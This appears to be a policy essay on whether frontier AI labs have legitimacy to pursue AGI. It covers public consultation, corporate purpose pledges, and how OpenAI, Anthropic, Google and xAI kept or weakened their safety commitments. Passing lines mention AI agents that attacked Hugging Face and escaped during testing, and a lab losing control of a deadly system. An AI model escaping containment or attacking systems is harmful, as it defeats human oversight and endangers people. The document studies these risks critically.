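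The labs' recent statements follow this pattern. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say "in how this technology is used", which assumes that someone will build it. OpenAI insists that people should control the future, but in the same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In practice, both companies have offered the public a say over AI's use and the limits on it, after deciding for themselves that it should exist. Amodei has also gone further, saying in a passage that Lifland quotes that the government should be able to block the training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. A law like that would give the public's representatives a power to refuse that a mission statement can't give them.

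### When would OpenAI stop and assist?

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is the clearest limit on the argument for leading, because it commits the company to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and start helping it. The clause needs a procedure, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and describe what it had done to prepare.

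OpenAI would need to choose someone to judge its rivals and get that person access to the rivals' confidential information. It would also need to define assistance, because lending a rival some safety researchers is a very different sacrifice from handing over computing power or a trained model. Competition law might restrict some of these arrangements, so OpenAI would be wise to discuss them with regulators in advance.

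OpenAI has written this kind of procedure elsewhere. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release, names the capabilities that count as critical and makes a Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has reached them. When the model Astra approached the critical level for cyberattacks in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. But OpenAI hadn't written the safeguards for a critical model in advance, as it was meant to under the framework, and Not For Private Gain complains that it was improvising them. OpenAI has had eight years to write a procedure for the stop-and-assist clause, and that procedure would be harder to improvise because it requires a rival's cooperation.

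The clause also suits a race with one clear leader. Suppose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all came close to AGI within a few months. Each lab could say that no rival was getting there "before we do", so the clause would do nothing in the situation OpenAI wrote it to prevent. OpenAI could fix this by agreeing with its rivals to all slow down once any of them reached a certain level.

Anthropic has no equivalent clause. Amodei says that if his company ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This is an avowal of intention by Philip Pettit's test, and Anthropic's leaders decide for themselves whether they still believe AI can be built safely.

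### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has, however, slowed down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic needed the time to better align the model and secure its weights, which thieves could use to run it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

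Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would have given up half its lead. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made other sacrifices too. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches.

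Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and Amodei announced several things at once. Still, it counts against the idea that shareholders will punish a lab for any delay.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland says this is probably slightly too low. By that estimate, each week of delay postpones them by less than half a day. The effect is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its research.

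The estimate leaves out some of what Amodei wanted from the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but that count doesn't show how many serious problems remain. Nobody outside the company can yet judge the alignment of a model that Anthropic hasn't trained.

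Anthropic's other new restriction may do more to slow AI down. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project predicts that if Anthropic kept this up through the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every company. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

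| Waiting period | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | 37 days |
| 60 days, the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law | 126 days |

Even the 60-day rule would provide only about a third of the year Amodei gives as the minimum needed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 km/h after reading about the 14 days.

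Häggström is right about the size of the step. But the gap between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect from a company willing to slow down a little on its own and much more if its rivals have to do the same. That supports Amodei's case for a law, and it also means a careful leading company can achieve only a small part of the slowdown alone.

Outsiders also can't yet tell how much the six-week pause changed. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that a whistleblower would probably come forward if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic's outside evaluators could answer the question more reliably by publishing what the company had planned to train in November and what it did with its computers instead.

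## Who gave the labs the right to set a goal for everyone?

Suppose a wealthy engineer dams the river above a town to give everyone there free electricity. She builds exactly what she said she would, builds it well, and never charges anyone. She has kept her word, but the people living below the dam can still ask who gave her the right to build it.

People can ask who gave an AI lab the right to set a goal for everyone even if the lab keeps every commitment it has made. About a dozen people founded OpenAI, seven founded Anthropic and three founded DeepMind. They set out to change billions of lives without asking the people concerned, and a lab can't answer that complaint by keeping its promises. To someone who wants nobody to build AGI, a lab that pursues its mission faithfully is worse than one that neglects it. She can refuse the lab's promise, but AGI would still affect her.

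Sam Altman understood this complaint by 2016, when he told The New Yorker that if he weren't involved, he would wonder, "Why do these f***ers get to decide what happens to me?" *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, an essay by Louise Liebeskind in The New Atlantis, quotes this along with his plan at the time to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, which OpenAI still doesn't have ten years later.

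### Should everyone affected have a say?

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle. It explains why the people below the dam have a complaint even if the engineer means well.

Taken literally, the principle covers far too much. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the men should vote on it. Robert Goodin, who defends the principle, accepts that almost any decision could affect almost anyone, and that a consistent version would therefore give the whole world a vote on nearly everything.

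A narrower version is more plausible. People deserve a say in a decision if it puts their most important interests at stake, they can't avoid its effects, and nobody else has a better claim to decide alone. The suitors don't get a say under this version, because the woman has a much stronger claim to choose her own husband. Most businesses don't have to give outsiders a say either. A new bakery may ruin an old one, but the old baker can find other work.

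AGI would affect nearly everyone who earns a living. Google DeepMind, which is trying to build it, gives most of those people no say. It belongs to Alphabet, where Google's two founders have long held a majority of the votes. A teacher in Jakarta can't vote them out or vote for the American politicians who might regulate the company.

She currently has no say, and the principle doesn't settle how much she should have. A veto would be too much, because if all eight billion people had one, nothing could go ahead.

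### Speaking for people who didn't ask

The singer Bono once said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. The political theorist Michael Saward argues in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that much representation works this way. Someone claims to stand for a group and describes the group in a way that suits the claim. The group's members can then accept the claim, dispute it or ignore it. Saward considers the claim democratically legitimate, for the time being, if enough of the people it is about accept it under conditions that let them judge it freely.

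A company can want to please its customers without claiming to represent them, and OpenAI's mission sentence could express only that kind of wish. But OpenAI also claims a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and Altman went further in 2017 when he spoke of being accountable only to humanity. *Myth vs. Facts*, by the campaign group CANI, quotes a fuller version of his remark, in which he said OpenAI was trying to build a program "truly smarter than a human in every way" and then work out how it could benefit humanity. That describes humanity as a group waiting for its share of AGI, and many people may not recognise themselves in the description.

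In a late 2025 survey of 51,993 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), itself an AI lab, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts had the highest, at 43%.

Other polls had similar results. In one, 64% of American adults said AI is moving too fast and 8% said it is moving too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

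Americans may still support what the labs hope to achieve. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer, which the labs often promise, among their top three hopes for AI. So the labs' claim to be building something useful may pass Saward's test, even though their claim to be the right people to decide fails it, at least in the United States. Judging a mission about all of humanity would require evidence from far more countries, including some, such as China and Indonesia, where people tend to be more enthusiastic about AI.

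The polls don't identify a better decision-maker, though. Only 20% of Anthropic's respondents trusted the federal government to decide, yet 71% wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Many people apparently want outside oversight of the labs, even from institutions they don't much trust.

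### What the labs have tried

Laura Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017) asks when an unelected organisation can legitimately represent people. Oxfam, for example, speaks for poor farmers in debates about trade. Montanaro argues that this is legitimate if the organisation gives the people affected by a decision a political voice, and if those people can authorise it and hold it to account. They might do this by joining it, protesting against it or supporting a rival. A common danger is that the organisation answers to its donors instead.

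Anthropic fails the second condition. The public doesn't choose the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and can't remove them. Employees, large customers and suppliers of computing power have more influence over Anthropic than the people it hopes to benefit do.

The labs have, however, asked members of the public how their models should behave:

| Exercise | Participants | Selection | What changed |
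|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A survey company sought a representative sample of people already familiar with AI | One principle in Claude 3's constitution |
| OpenAI's grants for democratic input, 2023 | At least 500 required for each of ten projects | Each team recruited its own | Free software and a new team at OpenAI, but no binding decisions |
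| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | People who could read English, about a third of them in the US | Some of the rules for OpenAI's models |

Anthropic's exercise gave the public the most freedom. Anthropic uses a list of principles, called a constitution, to train a model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how participants voted on principles and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, and the researchers kept those that both main opinion groups supported. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

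Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. But the public's constitution never replaced Anthropic's. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that Anthropic should have done much more. He points out that its 79-page constitution of January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment, and says the company proved public input was possible and then ignored it. This is a little harsh, given the change to Claude 3. The 2026 text also asks Claude to be even-handed about politics, which is close to what the public wanted, though nothing shows that the experiment was the reason.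 But Abiri is right that publishing a constitution doesn't give a company the authority to write it.

The experiment also shows how much a company still decides when it consults people. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, so Anthropic left out the statements on both sides. That was a sensible way to produce a usable list, but it left the company to decide one of the hardest questions.

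OpenAI began by paying other people to design such processes. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each from OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI wrote that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but it limited the grants to questions about how models behave and said the results weren't binding, "at least for now". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found people recruited online to be unusually optimistic about AI, and many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Two teams found that participants became more confident that the public could help guide AI.

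OpenAI's new team then ran the 2025 survey. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with an AI model's interpretation of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the two agreed about 80% of the time. The participants never read the Model Spec themselves, and OpenAI had trained the interpreting model on human preferences, which may have raised the figure.

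OpenAI's staff decided what to do with the results. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content but declined or postponed other changes, partly because participants hadn't considered risks such as mass political manipulation. Those decisions may well have been wise, but the public could only make suggestions, so it didn't authorise anything. OpenAI acknowledged that its process might not provide enough legitimacy, and said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules.

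The small number of participants isn't the main problem, because a random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether it represents a city or the world. In November 2024 Altman suggested using AI to ask billions of people about their values (Confino, 2024, *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*). That could include many more people but wouldn't give them power over the company's decisions.

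Who chooses the questions matters more. Cohen and Suzor cite the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who warned in 1969 that officials can use consultation to claim they considered every side while changing nothing. The labs' three exercises did change a few things, but the lab running each one never asked participants whether it should build AGI, how quickly, or how much risk it could take with their lives.

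### Gifts and risks

A lab could reply that nobody needs permission to do good. In 1985 the service club Rotary International set out to help rid the world of polio without a worldwide vote. Scientists choose which diseases to study, and philanthropists which causes to fund. If every public aim needed a mandate from everyone it might help, very little would get done.

This is a good defence of much of what the labs do. In 2022 Google DeepMind published free predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist who distrusts the predictions can ignore them. Someone who doesn't want a chatbot's help can usually do without it, though this gets harder if her employer insists on it.

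But people can't decline a risk the way they can decline a gift, and charities and scientists have to respect that too. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for moving genes between organisms, and its neighbours in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about what might escape. The city council stopped the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the question. Early in 1977 the board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the city agreed. The people exposed to the danger thus helped set the terms for research whose aim Harvard's scientists had chosen.

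In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This is a better test than requiring the consent of everyone put at risk, a rule so strict that it would ban driving. Driving can pass Hansson's test because, although a pedestrian faces danger from other people's cars, she can drive too, ambulances reach her by road, and drivers need licences and insurance.

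OpenAI has trouble meeting this test because the gains and risks of AGI could fall very unevenly. Suppose that building AGI quickly carries a 2% chance of killing everyone. Suppose it would also cut a cancer patient's chance of dying in the next five years from 40% to 10%, so she gains far more than she risks. If it cut a healthy child's chance only from 0.5% to 0.3%, he would be taking a 2% risk to avoid a 0.2% one. The gamble could look good on average across humanity and still be terrible for him.

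Liebeskind describes an interview that raises the same problem. A journalist asked Altman whether he would push a button to stop AI if it had a 5% chance of ending the world. He replied, "I would push a button to slow it down." That answer is more cautious than many executives would give, but slowing down still wouldn't give the people who would die if AI ended the world a say in the decision.

OpenAI also wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it didn't think it "possible or desirable for society to stop [AGI's] development forever". If OpenAI is right, the risk would be harder to avoid, but that wouldn't mean anyone had agreed to it.

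### Have governments given permission?

A lab might also say that elected governments can regulate it whenever they like, so if they let it continue, the public has had its say. OpenAI accepts that governments should have this role. A June 2026 statement reproduced by MLex (2026) says that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules" and that no single lab should decide how fast AI develops. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

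The argument is reasonable in a country whose legislature has debated the risks and voted to accept them. It is weaker where legislators haven't acted, because the absence of a law doesn't mean they decided to accept the risks. They may be divided, busy or waiting for someone else to act.

The labs influence these decisions as well. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* argues that lobbying by OpenAI and Microsoft contradicts OpenAI's democratic language. Lobbying isn't wrong in itself. OpenAI has supported several state safety laws, but in its June policy agenda it also wanted a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same risks. A company might sensibly prefer one set of rules to fifty, but the more a lab helps to write the rules, the less it can cite them as proof that the public independently approved of its work.

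Governments also represent only their own citizens. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri writes that the US military used Claude the following month to help identify targets in its strikes on Iran. Abiri concludes that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide such questions, not one chief executive. That would be an improvement, but a vote in Congress wouldn't give Iranians a say. Only a treaty could come close to doing so, and only if Iran's government represented its people.

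### Can accountability come afterwards?

Perhaps the public doesn't need to authorise the labs in advance, as long as it can hold them to account later. To support this, Liebeskind imagines Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine in 1712, inviting monarchs and peasants to a summit on how to use it. They couldn't have foreseen the Industrial Revolution, so their permission would have meant little. People can judge a technology much better once they have lived with it.

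For this to work, someone has to be able to find out what a lab did and make it change course. When an interviewer asked Altman in 2023 whether the world should trust him, he answered, "You shouldn't," and added that the board could fire him, according to Fast Company Middle East. The board fired him that November, but he was back within days. A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but answers only to one state's voters.

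Meta's Oversight Board is a possible model. It can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and has done so. One of its founding members recommends a similar body for AI in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, but admits that Meta chose many of the board's first members, provides all its money and can ignore its wider recommendations. An AI version would choose its own members and get its funding from the whole industry. The founding member also warns that a body that only reacts to individual cases would be too slow for AI.

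Holding a lab accountable afterwards achieves more when the lab can undo its mistake. Neighbours can make a tenant repaint a shared hallway he painted orange without asking, but they can't make him bring back the old courtyard tree he cut down. When ChatGPT answers political questions unfairly, OpenAI can correct it, and a strong outside board could make up for the lack of a vote beforehand. But if a lab loses control of a system that then kills millions of people, the victims can't hold anyone to account.

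A lab must get permission from someone else before it makes a decision of the second kind. Anthropic has proposed that governments should be able to block or recall dangerous AI deployments. The power to block matters more, because a recall would help only if people survived the mistake. That power would also have to cover testing as well as deployment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing.

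## Do companies that pledge a purpose behave differently?

People who can't control an AI lab may still hope to predict its behavior from its pledges. That works only if companies that announce a public purpose behave differently from companies that don't. There are too few AI labs to establish whether they do, but researchers have studied the question in business generally.

A pledge might predict good conduct because careful companies are keener to make one, or it might change how a company behaves. Suppose half of 100 companies are careful and half are careless, and 40 of the careful ones and 20 of the careless ones pledge to put human rights before profit. A country where they all do business then starts a war. Of the careful companies, 60% leave, and of the careless ones, 30% leave, with the same rates among those that pledged and those that didn't. Overall, half of the companies that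 pledged leave (30 of 60), compared with 37.5% of the others (15 of 40). Companies that pledged were more likely to leave, even though the pledge didn't change any company's decision.

### The Business Roundtable's promise to everyone

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, made the pledge that researchers have studied most closely. Since 1997 it had held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement committing them to "deliver value to all" of their stakeholders, including employees, customers, suppliers and communities. Like the AI labs' missions, the statement named a very broad group of beneficiaries and gave them no way to enforce it.

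Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, tested whether the statement was a real commitment or public relations. They collected more than 600 corporate documents from the 128 listed American companies that had signed it, and looked for changes over the next two years. Most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first, including most of those updated since signing. Shareholders at 26 of the companies proposed ways of putting the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most replied that signing hadn't required them to change anything.

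This is strong evidence about what the companies thought they had agreed to, though they had a legal reason to understate it. It is weaker evidence about how they treated people, because a company can raise wages without rewriting its guidelines.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) looked at conduct instead. It compared 141 listed signatories with other companies, weighted to match them in size and industry. The main data were penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking federal laws, especially environmental and labour laws. The signatories broke these laws more often than their peers and paid more in penalties. They also spent more on lobbying, and their carbon emissions were no lower and sometimes higher. None of this improved relative to their peers after they signed.

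The study's main weakness is the short period it covers after signing, as Raghunandan and Rajgopal acknowledge. Companies might take longer than that to change, and much of the period fell in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted workplaces and inspections.

The best evidence in favour of the statement comes from *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024), which found that signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record. Their scores for the treatment of employees and communities were already high in 2019 and rose further in later years.

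Dammann and Lawrence explain this by arguing that a chief executive who signs the statement and then acts against it risks public embarrassment for hypocrisy. That risk is greater for someone who never meant it, so sincere executives are more likely to sign. On this account, investors can infer from a signature what an executive already values.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ESG scores, but they think the scores mostly reflect how much a company discloses. Penalty records seem to be better evidence because they come from regulators, not from the companies' own reports. Signatories' exits from Russia are harder to dismiss, since leaving could cost a company a great deal. But the signatories included many famous brands, whose customers may have pressed them to leave anyway. So the statement may have helped predict what companies would do, but there is little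 sign that it changed their behavior.

### Purposes in people's heads and in charters

A purpose might work better if the staff believe in it. In *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) measured purpose by how strongly 456,666 employees of 429 listed American companies agreed, in surveys over six years, with four statements such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". This measure had no relation to the companies' financial performance.

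Companies did do better, though, if their employees had a strong sense of purpose and also said that management was clear about where the company was going and how it would get there. Shares in these companies earned up to 7.6% a year more than their risk would explain. The link depended on middle managers and salaried professionals, not on senior executives or hourly workers.

Gartenberg and colleagues did not run an experiment, so something else could have caused both the clarity and the profits. They also measured success in money, which doesn't show whether anyone outside the company was better off. A tobacco company with proud staff and clear managers could do well on all of these measures. If the finding applies to AI labs, a mission matters most among the engineers and team leaders who decide whether to stop a test, and only if someone has clearly told them what it requires.

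A company can also write its purpose into its charter by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) examined 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, and matched each with 20 ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market. The two groups' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores didn't differ significantly. But with only 19 PBCs, a modest difference would have been hard to detect, and ESG scores are a poor measure of how companies behave.

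Only four of the 19 charters required a supermajority vote to end the company's PBC status or change its stated benefit. Thirteen of the other 15 required one to change other parts of the charter, so most of these companies knew how to make a clause hard to change and chose not to do it for their purpose. The nonprofit's veto at OpenAI and the founders' votes at Anthropic give those two companies stronger protections than most.

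Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of them too vague to be a reliable check on behaviour. They argue that a PBC's commitment is only as strong as its shareholders' willingness to give up profit for it. Their example is the online marketplace Etsy, which went public planning to become a PBC. After it missed its earnings targets, activist shareholders forced it to abandon the plan.

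Companies that pledge a purpose often fail to meet even simple duties. Most American states with benefit corporations require them to publish reports on the good they do, but Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, found that fewer than 10% of early benefit corporations had complied.

### Scoring the AI companies

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. A company got a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately, agreed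 about three-quarters of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. The table gives some of the results, with each company's legal form at the time.

| Company | Score | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | For-profit under a nonprofit's control |
| Anthropic | 80% | PBC |
| Google | 77% | Ordinary corporation |
| Microsoft | 73% | Ordinary corporation |
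| Amazon and Meta | 67% each | Ordinary corporations |
| Inflection | 37% | PBC |
| Apple | 13% | Ordinary corporation |

OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest, which is some evidence that companies with a mission do better. But Google and Microsoft were close behind, and Inflection, another PBC, scored much lower (it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024). The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies building the most advanced models. So whether a company was at the frontier predicted its score better than its legal form did.

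The 16 companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. Half of them didn't make models that produce either, so they got these points more or less automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84%. The 16 companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. They averaged about 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have acted, because Wang and colleagues counted only what it had made public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. The scores can also be too generous, since the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company undermined it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with a charity that fights child abuse, although encryption on its platforms makes such abuse harder to detect.

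The larger problem is that every company in the study had signed, so the study has no comparison group of similar companies that hadn't. Some would surely have tested their models and published the results without signing. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be the same selection effect as in the example of the war.

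At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding set of promises. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to say in it which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below an intolerable level.

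Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 12 companies with published frameworks, which leaves eight of the 20 without one. The 12 include ordinary corporations such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, so companies evidently publish safety frameworks even without a mission to benefit humanity. Publishing a framework is also easier than following it, and the count doesn't show whether any company has followed its own or would stop developing a model that it couldn't make safe.

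### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), which compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three labs with different legal structures. The paper treats their missions as similar, so if legal structure mattered much, the labs should behave differently when their missions cost them money. Lévesque concludes that they don't, and that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

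Lévesque gives the plausible reason that building advanced AI costs so much that the labs depend on investors. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report, Lévesque also predicts that the labs will have even less incentive to put their missions first once they are listed, although shareholders and securities law will give the public new ways to press them.

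The general direction seems right, but "any tensions" is too strong. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use in February 2026, despite its Pentagon contract. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Anthropic also postponed training its next model, though it announced this after Lévesque's report came out. These decisions put money at risk, but none threatened either company's survival, so we can't tell from them what a lab would do if one did.

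The comparison also can't separate the effect of a lab's structure from the effects of what the labs have in common. It covers only three companies, and they compete for the same customers, staff and chips. A lab's structure might restrain it somewhat and still leave it behaving much like its rivals, because they are all under such strong pressure. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits and needs investors' money far less than the other two, yet it has dropped one of the clearest pledges any lab has made. This suggests that competition can weaken a pledge even when a lab isn't short of capital.

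### What happened to specific pledges

Missions are hard to score because people disagree about what they require. Narrower pledges are easier to check.

| Pledge | Wording | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | It would not design AI for weapons, or for other technology meant to injure people | Left the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in October 2018; deleted the exclusion in February 2025 | Global competition in AI, which democracies should lead |
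| xAI, March 2023 | As a Nevada benefit corporation, to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment" | Ended the status by May 2024 | None known |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | To put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into aligning superintelligence over four years | Dissolved the team in May 2024; former staff said it never got close to that share | It was spreading the work across the company |
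| Anthropic, September 2023 | To pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures | Replaced in February 2026 with a narrower undertaking to delay | Stopping alone wouldn't help if less careful rivals carried on |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | To have stronger safeguards ready before releasing a model that needed them | Kept in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, though it had narrowed the security standard about a week earlier | It couldn't rule out that the model needed them |
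| OpenAI, April 2025 | To stop developing a model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards | Still in force, but missing from a second framework of May 2026 | The second framework is for complying with California and EU law |

Google's pledge lasted more than six years and affected at least one large decision. When Google withdrew from the Pentagon contract, it said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, although it also lacked some of the necessary security approvals. Google had warned in 2018 that its list of excluded uses might evolve, which makes the deletion less of a breach. But the staff who had campaigned for the exclusion could reasonably have expected it to remain even if the competition changed.

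OpenAI's computing pledge is hard to test, although it looks exact, because outsiders don't know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the four years don't end until July 2027. In August 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", which could include making ChatGPT refuse rude requests. The original pledge was for a much harder and less commercial problem. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, most recently the one responsible for preparedness. A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, but it is then harder to check how much of the work continues.

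xAI's status was worth more in law than most. Gizmodo reported its registration along with the wording in the table. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, noted that Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its purpose, while Delaware doesn't. The institute still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in July 2025. A month later CNBC reported that, according to state records, xAI had given up the status over a year before. So the lab that was most exposed to a lawsuit by its state over its benefit-corporation purpose removed that exposure without telling the public.

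Anthropic never announced a pause under its original 2023 policy. In February 2026 it kept only a commitment to delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Nine months later it delayed training anyway. So a lab can slow down without a firm promise to do so, and the promise alone can't have caused the delay. But Anthropic's leaders could choose how long the November delay lasted and end it when they liked. They would have had less freedom to do so under the 2023 wording.

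Google and Anthropic both pointed to competition when they weakened their pledges. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it, too, might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A pledge offers little protection among competing companies if it lapses whenever one of them behaves worse.

We can't use the table to work out what share of pledges the labs keep, because journalists and campaigners look for broken promises, and kept ones make little news. For example, Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing safety information with the US government because both had agreed to let its AI Safety Institute test their models, but few people would think to mention that as a promise kept.

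### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has one safety document that it wrote for itself, the Preparedness Framework, and another that it wrote for regulators. The second, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, is meant to satisfy California's 2025 AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared them:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
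|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | They help to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | It judges threats, capabilities and safeguards | Not given this responsibility |
| Models that OpenAI uses internally | Covered | Mostly not covered |

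OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the second framework, so the difference between it and the Preparedness Framework suggests which commitments the company is willing to be punished for breaking. OpenAI could fairly reply that a document written for regulators doesn't have to include everything the company does, and that the Preparedness Framework still applies. The last row matters most after the Hugging Face attack, because that attack began in testing.

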